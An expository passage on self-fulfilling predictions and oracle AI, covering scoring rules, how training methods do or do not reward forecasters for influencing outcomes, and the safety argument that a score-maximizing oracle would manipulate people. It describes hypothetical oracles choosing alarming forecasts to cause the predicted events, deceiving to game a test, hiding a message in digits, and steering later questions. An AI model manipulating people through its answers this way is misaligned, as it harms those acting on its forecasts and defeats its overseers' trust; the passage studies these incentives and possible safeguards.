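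Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy about presents. A man who wants his gift to match his partner's desires could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks, or he could pay attention to her and buy what he thinks she already wants. The pill will probably produce a better match, but paying attention would make him a better giver. Similarly, they say, the rules of rational belief are good means of achieving accuracy in the right way, by fitting beliefs to the world.

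This is a sensible account of what we want from beliefs, but it concedes a good deal to Carr. It now depends mostly on the condition "in the right way", which a measure of accuracy doesn't include. An ordinary scoring rule rewards a match between belief and fact, whether the forecaster achieved it by looking at the evidence or by handing out pills.

Carr also finds a case where holding the probability fixed gives an odd result. Suppose you think there is a 0.5 probability that you will have a particular belief tomorrow. If you do have it, being certain that you have it would be exactly right. But if you judge your options today with that probability fixed, certainty has an expected squared error of 0.5, while staying at 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. So you should plan to be unsure about your own belief even while you have it. Konek and Levinstein avoid this result by assuming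 that people always know what they believe, which is a strong assumption.

Even a unique fixed point may not be what the evidence supports. Carr imagines that your chance of success will be 0.5 above or below your degree of belief, unless you believe exactly 0.79, in which case it will be 0.79. Only that belief is accurate. It is also the best one if you count a belief's influence on the outcome, since its expected squared error is 0.17 and any other belief's is at least 0.25. But Carr sees no reason to think that the evidence supports success to degree 0.79. One could reply that no other belief survives once you notice that you have it. That explains why you would stay at 0.79 if you were there, but it doesn't show that your evidence led you there.

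### Who moves first

We can express the disagreement as a game between two players. The forecaster chooses p and receives S(p, q). The second player stands for the world and chooses q, the probability of the outcome, with a payoff of −(q − f(p))². We use this payoff because it makes f(p) the second player's best reply to p, not because it describes what the depositors want.

Suppose first that the players move at the same time. In an equilibrium, the second player chooses q = f(p), and the forecaster chooses p = q because the scoring rule is strictly proper. The equilibria are therefore exactly the fixed points. At the bank, for example, if both players choose 0.6, the forecaster's quadratic score is 0.52. She would score 0.82 if both chose 0.9, but only 0.34 if she switched to 0.9 alone. So she has no reason to switch, although she would be better off at the other equilibrium.

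If the forecaster moves first, she knows that the second player will see p and reply with f(p). She then chooses the performatively optimal forecast. In the bank example, she forecasts that a run is certain. In Bob's case, the first mover chooses certainty, whereas every degree of belief is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

In both stories, the forecaster moves first, since the depositors react after the paper comes out and Bob's confidence comes before his jump. Konek and Levinstein don't deny this, but they claim that when we assess whether Bob's belief is rational, its effect on his chances shouldn't count in its favour. Printing a forecast, however, is an action, and they assess actions by their effects. So if they are right, Bob may remain uncertain, but it doesn't follow that a newspaper that wants a high score has any reason to print 0.6. Its forecaster would stay at 0.6 only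 if she chose her forecasts as though q were already settled.

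## Which forecasters would act on the preference

Whether a forecaster acts on its preference for an extreme prophecy depends on how it learns or chooses its forecasts. Some ways of learning to forecast treat the outcome probabilities as fixed and others don't, so two forecasters facing the same depositors under the same strictly proper rule can make very different forecasts.

### Retraining on the last outcome

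Suppose the newspaper covers many banks like this one. Each month it gives them all the same forecast, records the fraction that suffer runs, and announces that fraction as the next month's forecast. Under any strictly proper rule, this would be the best forecast if the fraction stayed the same. The forecasts are p, f(p), f(f(p)) and so on, like the earlier sequence of corrections that began at 0.3.

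Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining gap by roughly the slope of f. The slope is 0.4 at the lowest fixed point (0.1) and 0.64 at the highest (0.9), so the gap shrinks near both. At the middle fixed point (0.6), the slope is 1.225, so the gap grows by more than a fifth each round. Every start below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and every start above it leads to 0.9. Forecasts that start near 0.6 can take many rounds to move away. A newspaper that starts at 0.59 announces 0.588 next and needs twenty rounds to get below 0.14.

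The newspaper's final forecast depends on its first forecast, not on the scoring rule. The rule with G(p) = p² gives a far higher expected score at 0.9 than at 0.1, but a newspaper that starts at 0.5 still ends at 0.1. If it picked its first forecast at random between 0 and 1, it would have a 60 per cent chance of ending at 0.1.

Retraining avoids the middle fixed point too, but only because that point is unstable. With more fixed points, retraining can settle on one that scores badly. Suppose f starts above the diagonal and crosses it at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The crossings at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are downward, and if f rises gently there, those points attract nearby forecasts. Retraining from anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 can then settle at 0.5, which has the lowest score of the five under every even-handed rule.

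### What ordinary gradient training leaves out

Machine-learning systems usually adjust in small steps. The model announces p and the outcome occurs. The training program then calculates how the score for that outcome would have changed if p had been slightly different, and moves the model in the better direction. With two outcomes, the average push is

G″(p)(f(p) − p).

This is the first term of the earlier formula for how fast the expected score changes. It leaves out the second term, f′(p)G′(p), which rewards the forecaster for shifting the outcome.

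A stop-gradient is an instruction to hold some quantity constant while calculating a gradient. Training on recorded outcomes doesn't need one, because the program has no formula for how depositors would have reacted to a different forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of training has the same effect on average as an explicit stop-gradient, and that it can converge to fixed points.

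Under the quadratic score, these are the pushes on the bank forecast with and without the missing term:

| Announced probability | Outcome held fixed | Influence counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.02 |

Starting from a forecast of 0.55, training that holds the outcome fixed lowers the forecast to 0.1, while training that counts the forecast's influence on the outcome raises it to 1. Even the full gradient, which includes this influence, can miss the best forecast because small steps only reach the nearest peak in the score. From starting points below about 0.516, it leads to the lower-scoring peak near 0.03.

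Gradient training may never settle on one forecast. In the intensive care example, Hudson notes that the forecast would fluctuate around the 70 per cent threshold. At or below the threshold, nine in ten of these patients die, so training raises the forecast. Above it, two in ten die, so training lowers the forecast. The upward push is proportional to 0.2 and the downward push to 0.5, so with very small steps the forecast spends about five-sevenths of its time at or below the threshold. Overall, 70 per cent of the patients die, which is bad but better than the 90 per cent who die when the forecaster maximizes its expected score.

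A similar choice arises for learning algorithms with a "no-regret" guarantee. Regret is the amount by which the best alternative forecaster would have outscored the algorithm, and the guarantee is that average regret per round shrinks to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues score the alternatives on the outcomes that the algorithm's own forecasts produced. They prove that, under this definition, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if average prediction error does. They contrast this with earlier work that scores each alternative on the outcomes that alternative would have produced. Under that definition, only algorithms that approach the performative optimum have no regret.

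Another model is a prediction market, in which traders bet on the event. If each trader has little weight in the market, the market's equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point, because a trader who can hardly move the price has little influence on the outcome.

### Learning which forecasts score well

With a policy-gradient method, by contrast, the model draws its announcement at random from a range of possibilities, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat announcements that scored well, regardless of why they did. If the model tries 0.6, 0.9 and 1 at banks like this one, and the depositors see each forecast, announcements of 1 get the best average quadratic score. Training can therefore teach the model to announce 1 even though nobody has told it that depositors read the paper.

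The same happens if the model keeps a running estimate of the average score for each possible announcement. If it tries them all often enough, the estimates converge to S(p, f(p)), and the announcement with the highest estimate is performatively optimal. A model that can predict how depositors will respond to each announcement can compute the best forecast without trials. A newspaper columnist could also learn to favor alarming predictions just by noticing that her most alarming ones tend to do well.

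These forecasters can make very different forecasts, as an example from the discussion of oracles shows. The forecaster announces a number x between −5 and 5. A number y is then drawn from a bell curve whose average and variance both depend on x, and the forecaster's loss is (x − y)². Its expected loss is the variance of y plus the squared gap between x and the average of y.

| Announced x | Average of y | Standard deviation of y | Expected loss |
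|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The two fixed points, −2 and 4, have losses of 1 and 16. A forecast of −2.5 is wrong by half a unit, but its loss is only 0.25 because y is perfectly predictable there.

Suppose a forecaster is unaware of its influence and always announces the average of every y it has seen. The fixed point at −2 is unstable, because moving x by one unit there moves the average of y by two, but the fixed point at 4 is stable. About seven in ten starting points lie above −2 and lead to 4. The rest lead down to −5, the edge of the permitted range, where the forecaster stays. From most starting points, its expected loss is higher after it has finished learning than at the start. An unaware forecaster therefore doesn't make the world more predictable in this example, since it usually ends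 at the fixed point where the outcome is hardest to predict.

An aware forecaster tests each possible announcement and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. If it may announce only whole numbers, it chooses −2 or −3, which have the same average loss. If tenths are allowed, it can find −2.5. But the example includes a narrow trick near 2.5 that brings the loss down to zero. The trick represents an answer that deceives people or hacks the test. A forecaster that can try 2.5 finds the trick and then repeats it forever.

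### Selection from outside

Few developers would deliberately train a forecaster to exploit its influence, but Hudson lists four ways a forecaster could come to do so anyway. A model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, because its developers designed it to or because it learned to. Some pressure other than gradient descent, such as economic competition, might favour models that exploit their influence. A model trained only on historical data might apply what it learned in a setting where its forecasts affect outcomes, with unexpected results. Or developers might build powerful models without using gradients.

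Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated the effect of selection with a small prediction task. A model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error on both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss on the first number, so it lowers the total loss if the second number's variance is larger than that. But the benefit comes one step too late for ordinary gradient descent to reinforce the prediction that caused it, and models trained that way did not learn to exploit the effect.

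Adding an outer loop changed the result, even though the scoring formula and the inner learning method stayed the same. In population-based training, several models learn in parallel, and at intervals the program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models whose predictions had made the task easier had lower losses, so the program copied them, which could lead to high rates of failure. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warn that a seemingly harmless change to training can reveal it.

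They found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Since they built the possibility of drift into the simulation, we can't use it to estimate how much of this happens in real services. As a remedy, they proposed rotating models among separate copies of the environment, so that a model that made one copy more predictable would be moved to another before it could benefit. This worked in the small tests but not in the recommender.

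Oesterheld and colleagues later applied the point to forecasting. If a developer tries many learning algorithms and keeps the one with the highest total score, this search favours algorithms that maximize S(p, f(p)). It can therefore undo the protection of a stop-gradient.

Selection rewards influence mainly when competitors forecast different outcomes. Suppose twenty newspapers each forecast whether there will be a run on their own town's bank, and their common owner closes the ones with the lowest quadratic scores. A paper that always says a run is certain outscores one that stays at 0.9, so the closures favour exaggeration even if no editor has considered how forecasts affect depositors. If all twenty forecast the same bank, a more predictable outcome raises all their scores by the same amount, so the owner keeps the most accurate papers. Joint scoring removes the preference for predictable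 outcomes for the same reason.

### What historical data cannot settle

Historical data contain no outcomes that the model's own forecasts affected, so a model that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can do equally well throughout training. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its prediction and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account.

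An event can have two forecasts that would each be accurate if announced, such as 80 per cent and 30 per cent. An oracle that maximizes its expected score announces 80 per cent, which earns 0.68 under the quadratic score instead of 0.58. An oracle that simply reports its honest estimate has no preference between the two, so something else must determine which one it announces.

Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect training to produce an honest reporter rather than a score maximizer. Both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score maximizer must also calculate which forecast to announce. On historical data, this extra calculation always gives the same answer as honesty, so training doesn't reward it. The argument is plausible for a model that learns only to match past outcomes, but weaker for one that already searches for high-scoring actions in other tasks, because that model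 has learned to do this kind of calculation.

An honest reporter may still need to find a fixed point. To predict what depositors will do, it may have to predict what an oracle exactly like itself will tell them, which depends on what that oracle expects them to do, and so on. If the calculation stops at a fixed point, the process is similar to retraining but doesn't wait for real outcomes. It doesn't require a preference for high scores, but nobody would know in advance which fixed point it would reach.

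Training also leaves open what an oracle would do after it has answered. It might try to maximize its expected score only at the moment of forecasting, or it might want the forecast to look good in hindsight. Its performance on past data doesn't show which, because it had no chance to influence those outcomes. A newspaper that wanted its forecast of a 0.9 risk of a bank run to look good in hindsight would have a reason to publish alarming editorials for the next week. An oracle that only answers questions might use its answers to other questions to help make its forecast come true.

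### Caring about later scores

Rubi and Johannes distinguish myopic oracles, forecasters that consider each prediction in isolation, from non-myopic ones, which consider how today's answer affects their other scores. A non-myopic oracle might give a poor forecast now if doing so would bring it easier questions later.

If an oracle maximizes its total score, adding a constant to every score changes the value of being asked another question, even though the constant makes no difference to a single forecast. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast of a yes-or-no event earns at least 0.5 on average, so the oracle scores best with as many questions as possible, preferably easy ones. The logarithmic score is never positive, so the same oracle scores best with no questions at all. Rubi and Johannes make the same contrast between an oracle that maximizes its total accuracy and one that minimizes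 its total inaccuracy. In either case the oracle has an incentive to influence what people do next.

Myopia would remove this motive but not the original preference. In the bank example, a myopic newspaper still does best by announcing that a run is certain, because its forecast affects depositors within a single question. Rubi and Johannes think many training procedures may well produce myopic oracles by default, but say they know of no way to guarantee myopia or test for it. They add that a myopic oracle might still help its past and future copies if it treats its own choice as evidence about theirs.

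### Language models trained to forecast

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast, often with a proper score as the reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose reward is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast. Training methods in this field include policy gradients, which could in principle teach a model to exploit its influence on the outcomes it forecasts.

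The choice of training questions has mostly prevented this. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports training an eight-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 samples and 2,000 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. *AlphaBet* (2026) also uses resolved questions. A model's forecast of a 2024 election can't change the result once the election is over. The reaction function is therefore flat, and a strictly proper reward favours honest forecasts however developers maximize it.

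*AlphaBet* includes a proof that depends on forecasts not changing the outcomes. The paper trains a model to maximize its total score across several forecast dates, and proves that this is the same as minimizing two gaps. Roughly, these are the points the model loses by lacking information and by misreporting what its information implies. The proof subtracts the model's total from the best achievable total, which is a fixed number when the outcomes are fixed. If forecasts could change the outcomes, the model could also raise its total by making events more predictable. An early forecast might then raise the score at every later date, which would give the model the same incentive to improve later scores as a non-myopic oracle.

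*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* adds a bonus to the Brier score for naming the correct answer to a free-form question. The bonus doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't discourage the model from reporting its confidence honestly. But if the model could influence events, the bonus would give it an additional reason to make its own answer come true, like the investor's bonus for a successful project.

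Extreme forecasts from these models aren't evidence that they are trying to influence events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push predictions towards 0 or 100 per cent, and treats this as a sign that the model has probably stopped searching and reasoning properly. This can happen even when every outcome is already fixed and no forecast can change it. An overconfident model will score badly on new questions, whereas the newspaper's forecast that a run is certain scores well because the run usually follows.

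A serious drawback of resolved questions is that the model may already have seen the answers in its training text. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes this problem and recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. Some developers have also trained models on open questions. This prevents leaked answers, but it means the outcomes are not yet fixed when the model makes its forecasts.

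*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. At eight each evening, it collects typically about 2,000 questions due to resolve the next day and keeps about 500. The models search the web and give a probability for each one. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the models. Three open-source models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. According to the paper, earlier work with outcome-based rewards used only questions that had already resolved. One model was trained on 110,000 events from the betting site Polymarket, and another on about 10,000 historical questions.

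Forecasts could therefore influence outcomes, which they couldn't before, but there is little reason to think they did. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85 degrees Fahrenheit, which a forecast can't affect. For other questions, someone would have to see a forecast and act on it within a day, but the daily cycle that Han and colleagues describe stores the forecasts for scoring without passing them to any readers.

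If a developer did publish such forecasts, even a small influence might be enough for a model to learn from. Suppose a model can raise an event's probability from 0.9 to 0.91 and forecasts it accurately in both cases. Its expected quadratic score rises by only 0.016, while the score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.48. Averaging over roughly 900 similar questions would reduce the noise to the size of the gain, and a system that handles 500 questions a day would pass that number in two days.

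Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, would weaken the incentive. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and training favours the attempts that scored better than the others. If all the attempts are scored against the same real outcome, a more predictable outcome raises all their scores, as it did for the twenty newspapers with one bank. An attempt then gains mainly by being more accurate than the others. This protection would disappear if each attempt went to a different group of readers and was scored against its own outcome.

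## The argument that an oracle would make the world more predictable

If developers published an oracle's forecasts and trained it on what followed, they might create a machine that gains whenever events become easier to predict. Several AI safety researchers have argued that such a machine would steer the world in a harmful direction even if accuracy were its only goal. Their argument has five premises:

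1. People act on the oracle's answers, and this changes what happens.
2. For some questions, several different answers would come true if announced.
3. The oracle picks its answer by the score it expects after people have reacted.
4. The best-scoring answers make the outcome more certain.
5. More certain outcomes tend to be worse for people.

Whether an oracle picks its answers by their expected score depends on how developers train it. The other premises concern the world and the scoring rule, and some are much weaker than others.

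### How the argument developed

The concern is at least five years older than the 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke to which Hudson dates it. In a 2012 forum discussion of oracle AI, one participant argued that a system that tries to be correct and can model the effects of its own predictions will issue self-fulfilling prophecies without regard for human values. Others replied that a predictor would do this only if someone had designed it to weigh the consequences of its output. One thought a single number was unlikely to do much damage, but was less sure about a long series of numbers.

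A later forum post, *Predictors as Agents*, gives an example from office politics. If an AI predicts that Alice will publicly denounce Bob, Bob may spread rumours about her, which may lead her to denounce him. If it predicts that she will support him, he may try to make peace, which may lead her to support him. According to the post, the AI will choose whichever outcome is simpler to predict.

Abram Demski's 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, explores the problem through a prediction machine and the people who argue over what it will do. In response, John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) offered money for good objections to his view that such a machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He thought the machine might know that the world contained an accurate predictor without treating that predictor as itself.

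One reply describes a machine that believes "the box on the desk" always issues whichever self-fulfilling prophecy will lead to the most paperclips. The box is the machine itself. Its owner asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a century. A gloomy answer would make him neglect the digital copies and keep everything on paper, which takes paperclips, so the machine expects the box to give that answer. It concludes that the records will probably be lost and says so, which makes its belief about the box true. The machine picks its prophecy for a reason unrelated to predictability, and it isn't trying to raise its score by influencing anyone.

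The fullest version of the argument is in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which discusses how people could safely use language models as predictors of the world. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein helped write it, wrote the forum post on oracles by "Rubi and Johannes", and contributed to the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, so much of the recent work comes from one small group.

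### Whether an answer affects its own subject

An oracle would be useless if nobody acted on its answers, but the first premise also requires those actions to affect the outcome that the question is about. People who carry umbrellas because of a forecast don't change the weather. Hudson gives inflation, crime and deaths in hospital as outcomes that predictions can affect, because consumers, police forces and patients respond to the predictions.

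Hubinger and colleagues use the stock market as an example. Suppose investors ask a model what a share will cost in a year and trade on the answer. If the model has this information, it has to account for the effect of its own prediction on the price. It could predict a fall, which would lead investors to sell and so cause the fall.

Forecasts can influence the outcome and still leave only one accurate answer. For there to be several, people must react so strongly, as in the bank example, that somewhere in the range of possible forecasts the outcome changes at least as much as the forecast does.

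Another example from the 2019 forum discussions shows that an accurate forecast can be far from what would have happened without it. A donor has written a charity a cheque for £1 million, but before handing it over he asks the charity to predict the amount. He then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction, or gives nothing if the prediction is zero. The only accurate prediction is therefore zero. If he had instead added £1 to the prediction, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction would have been £2 million.

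The example supports the claim that accurate forecasts can be arbitrarily bad, but only if the donor follows the prediction pound for pound. With a donor who moves halfway from £1 million towards the prediction and then subtracts £1, the accurate prediction is £999,998 and the charity loses £2. Real donors have budgets and reasons for giving, so they probably resemble the second donor more than the first.

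Questions about people's plans are more likely to have several accurate answers. Suppose the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks a trusted AI to predict next year's profit. If it says zero, he may assume that a disaster is coming and close the company. If it says £10 million, he may look for the one project that could earn that much, cancel the others and put all his money into it. Either prediction could come true, even if it is far from what he would have earned without asking.

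### Why a single safe answer isn't enough

For a model that reports fixed points, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by asking only questions that have a single accurate answer, and only when that answer is good. This wouldn't work for an oracle that maximises its expected score, because the highest-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point.

In Chan's example, the event's probability starts at 0.7 and moves part of the way towards the forecast. If it moves three-eighths of the way instead of a quarter, the oracle scores best by announcing that the event is certain. This raises the true probability to 0.81 and earns a quadratic score of 0.625, compared with 0.58 for the accurate forecast. If the event is a factory closure, the oracle has made the closure more likely and overstated the risk.

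The same calculation applies to an oracle that doubts its own influence. Suppose it thinks there is a 3/8 chance that readers will make its forecast come true, whatever it is, and a 5/8 chance that they will ignore it. It again expects its best score from forecasting with certainty, so an oracle can have a reason to manipulate people even when they will probably ignore it.

The damage can be much greater when people follow the forecast closely. For the event that Oesterheld and colleagues constructed, the only accurate forecast is 0.8, and a forecast of zero makes the true probability 0.024. If the event is a bank's survival, the bank would probably survive under the accurate forecast. But the oracle would score best by predicting that the bank will almost certainly fail, and the bank would then nearly always fail.

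The argument therefore requires only that the oracle have enough influence to make the outcome more predictable, not that several answers would come true. More questions meet this condition, but an answer with little influence also does little harm.

### Predictability of the question and of the world

Hubinger and colleagues expect a predictor of this kind to choose "highly stable worlds", because those are the easiest to predict accurately. But the score depends only on the outcome the question asks about, so an oracle can score well by making that outcome more certain even if it makes everything else less predictable.

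Suppose the bank's only stable fixed points are 0.1 and 0.91. If there is no run, life in the town goes on as before. If there is a run, the town could end up in any of eight equally likely situations, depending on which local firms fail and whether the panic spreads. The total Shannon entropy is the uncertainty about the run plus the uncertainty about what follows it:

| | Risk of a run 0.1 | Risk of a run 0.91 |
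|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a run | 0.325 | 0.303 |
| What happens afterwards | 0.208 | 1.892 |
| Total | 0.533 | 2.195 |

If the oracle must choose between these two accurate forecasts and receives a logarithmic score for predicting the run, it will announce 0.91. This reduces the uncertainty about the run by 0.022 but makes the town's future about four times as uncertain overall.

If the newspaper instead asks for the probabilities of all nine possible outcomes (no run, or a run followed by one of the eight situations), the logarithmic score of an accurate answer is minus the total in the bottom row. The oracle therefore prefers the forecast with a 0.1 risk of a run. The broader question makes it favour a more predictable town, which in this case is also the better one.

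For an oracle to favour a more predictable world in general, its score must depend on much more than one narrow question. This could happen, for example, if the oracle answers many questions and tries to maximise its total score. Suppose one false answer would make a thousand other events easier to predict, raising the expected quadratic score on each by 0.01. The oracle would expect to gain 10 points on those events and lose at most 2 on the false answer, because quadratic scores range from −1 to 1. A myopic oracle would not have this motive, because it tries to maximise only its score on the current question.

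Long answers could have a similar effect. A language model that predicts next year's news reports word by word receives a logarithmic score for every word, and the reports cover a great many events. Long answers also give the model far more ways to influence people. A probability rounded to two decimal places has only 101 possible values, while a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about 10^470 different replies of 100 tokens.

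*Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical, vastly superhuman predictor that finds a speech that makes listeners repeat it and then kill themselves, or behave very predictably in some other way. The post acknowledges that such a speech may not exist. It argues more plausibly that a complex environment probably contains very many self-fulfilling answers, and that a search among them could turn up strange ones.

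Even a numerical prediction could carry a message. In one example from the forum discussions, an AI predicts that a company will make a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Splitting the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and replacing each number with the matching letter of the alphabet gives SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly the predicted profit. It is hard to believe that anyone would act on this, but a long written answer could give such advice openly.

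A non-myopic oracle might also try to make its later questions easier. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this risk is greater when users feed a model's answers back into it as part of the next question. Even a model that cared only about its current score might then choose early answers that make later questions easier, if it didn't know which question in the sequence it was answering.

Even a score that covered nearly everything would depend on records of the world, which can be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. In an example they borrow from earlier work, a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera so that the diamond still seems to be in its vault. A predictor could score very well in that world by predicting the footage perfectly. If it could influence events, putting a fixed picture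 in front of the lens would raise its score as much as keeping the vault undisturbed.

### Whether predictable outcomes are worse

The usual argument for the last premise is that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones", as Hubinger and colleagues put it. Rubi and Johannes add that life is fairly chaotic, so in the most predictable worlds everyone may be dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. Hudson calls this the worst case and a possible threat to human existence.

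The comparison between the living and the dead is fair, but many good things are predictable too. A town with clean water has fewer surprises than a town with cholera, and people buy insurance and store food to make their lives more predictable. A bank certain to avoid a run is as predictable as one certain to suffer one.

Suppose someone asks an oracle whether a woman will be at work at nine tomorrow, and the true probability is 0.95. An accurate forecast earns an expected quadratic score of 0.905. This would rise to 1 if her death made her absence certain, or if a reliable train made her arrival certain. Because both score the same, the oracle's choice depends on what its answer can bring about, and an answer could surely persuade her to catch an earlier train more easily than it could cause her death.

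Medicine provides a more realistic case. Suppose a group of patients has received poor care in the past. A model trained on their records accurately predicts poor results. Doctors with too few beds may then decide that treating these patients is futile. The patients do badly, so the model still looks accurate.

An oracle with a choice of accurate forecasts could make this better or worse. Suppose doctors treat a patient only if the oracle puts the chance of survival at 0.5 or more. For each of the diseases below, two forecasts would be accurate, one that leads to treatment and one that doesn't.

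| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with treatment | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Chance of survival without treatment | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic score if treated | 0.52 | 0.905 |
| Quadratic score if untreated | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Best forecast | 0.1 | 0.95 |

Treatment raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points for disease A and 55 for disease B, so it is about equally valuable for both. But the oracle's forecasts lead doctors to withhold treatment for A and give it for B. In each case, the self-fulfilling forecast further from 0.5 has the higher expected score, as it does under any proper scoring rule that treats survival and death symmetrically.

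The result for disease A suggests a better argument for the premise than the one about dead people. When a bad outcome is nearly certain, the first improvements usually make it less certain. A new drug that turns certain death into an even chance of survival is a great advance, but it lowers the expected quadratic score from 1 to 0.5. An oracle that maximizes its score would have a reason to discourage people from trying the drug.

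The opposite happens when a good outcome is nearly certain. If 99 per cent of patients survive an operation, a change that made it more dangerous would at first make the result harder to predict, so the oracle would have a reason to discourage the change. The score rewards the oracle for preserving whatever outcome is already nearly certain, good or bad. An oracle would therefore do more harm in a field where most attempts fail, such as experimental medicine, than in one where things usually go well, such as commercial aviation.

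Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people would refuse to bring about a bad forecast. First, the forecast only has to look good, and people are poor judges of complicated, distant futures. Second, each person may do best by acting on a forecast that hurts everyone. For example, shareholders as a group would prefer the share price to rise, but a shareholder who hears that it will fall is better off selling.

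The claim that more certain outcomes tend to be worse is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the oracle chooses its forecast regardless of whether the outcome is good. This might do no harm when there are only two possible forecasts for one bank. It is much more worrying when the oracle has an enormous number of possible answers and a great deal of influence, because the highest-scoring answer could sacrifice anything the score doesn't measure. Hubinger and colleagues similarly object that the model would be optimising the world in a way that people neither asked for nor understood.

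### What evidence there is

The evidence for the full argument is mainly mathematics, thought experiments and toy models. None of the papers by Hubinger and colleagues, Rubi and Johannes, Oesterheld and colleagues, or Hudson reports a deployed AI that chose a forecast for its effect on the outcome. Hudson's toy networks did manipulate decisions, but he had built in the reward for doing so.

The case that predictions can affect outcomes is stronger than the case that any AI has exploited this. Rubi and Johannes mention the flash crash, the sudden fall in American share prices in May 2010, as a self-fulfilling prophecy involving systems that make predictions. However, trading programs act on their predictions by buying and selling, so the crash is weak evidence about an oracle that only publishes them. Rubi and Johannes also point to two prediction markets on whether a particular person would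 find a research or romantic partner. They suggest that a low probability could put people off by hinting at a hidden flaw, but they don't claim that this happened.

*Save 2050* (2026) proposes a worldwide public prediction platform. It warns that a trusted, gloomy forecast could come true by causing panic or resignation, and that such effects would grow with the platform's success. It presents this as a risk for the platform's designers to manage, not as a measured effect.

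A developer could measure the influence of an oracle's forecasts by publishing a random half of them and keeping the rest secret. If publication raised the frequency of some type of event from 60 to 65 per cent, the developer would have a good chance of detecting the increase with about 1,500 questions in each half.

Showing that the oracle chose its forecasts for their effect would be harder. One sign would be overconfidence that appeared only when the oracle knew people would see its forecast. For example, events it gave a probability of 0.8 might happen 80 per cent of the time when the forecast was secret but only 72.5 per cent of the time when it was public. A few hundred forecasts of each kind could reveal a gap of that size. But if the oracle chose the more certain of two accurate forecasts, there would be no gap, because events would happen as often as it said.

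## Designs that take the choice away from the oracle

Several researchers have looked for ways to question an oracle so that it has no choice between accurate forecasts, instead of trying to catch it choosing.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's "counterfactual oracle" answers every question, but a random device hides a few of its answers until the outcome is known. The oracle is scored only on the hidden answers. Nobody has read them, so they can't affect the outcome, and the expected score for announcing p is S(p, b), where b is the baseline, the probability of the outcome when people have seen no forecast. The baseline doesn't depend on p, so under a strictly proper rule the oracle does best by announcing b.

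Suppose the chance of a run at the bank is 0.3 when the newspaper prints nothing. A hidden forecast of 0.3 has an expected quadratic score of 0.58. A hidden forecast that a run is certain, which scored highest when forecasts were printed, has an expected score of −0.4. The oracle therefore always answers 0.3. Printing that figure calms depositors slightly and lowers the true risk to 0.246.

The design also removes the incentive for some kinds of deception. In the earlier example, where a forecaster announces a number between −5 and 5, announcing 2.5 deceived people in a way that reduced the loss to zero. Now suppose a random device replaces one announcement in ten with zero, and the forecaster learns only from those rounds. The deception no longer helps, because it works only if people receive the number 2.5, and in those rounds they receive zero. The outcome in those rounds averages 1, and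 in a simulation the forecast quickly settled there. But when people receive the forecast of 1, the outcome averages 2, so the forecast is off by an average of one unit in the nine rounds out of ten when people see it.

Heitzig's main objection is that the question assumes nobody learns the answer, which is false as soon as somebody reads it. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes what would have happened if nobody had read it, rather than what will happen.

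The error is small at the bank but large in Hudson's intensive care unit. If the hospital gives no extra care when it has no forecast, the oracle announces a 90 per cent risk of death. The hospital responds with extra care, and the risk falls to 20 per cent. The forecast is wrong by 70 percentage points, but it is probably the most useful thing the doctors could have heard. A counterfactual answer works well as a warning if readers understand it as one, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know what will happen once everybody has heard it.

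Hiding the answers can also fail because, as Rubi and Johannes point out, people who don't get an answer will ask again in different words. If the newspaper prints the second answer, depositors react to it, so the oracle influences the outcome used to score the hidden first answer. An oracle that answers p both times then earns S(p, f(p)) for the hidden answer, and its preference for the most extreme self-fulfilling prophecy returns.

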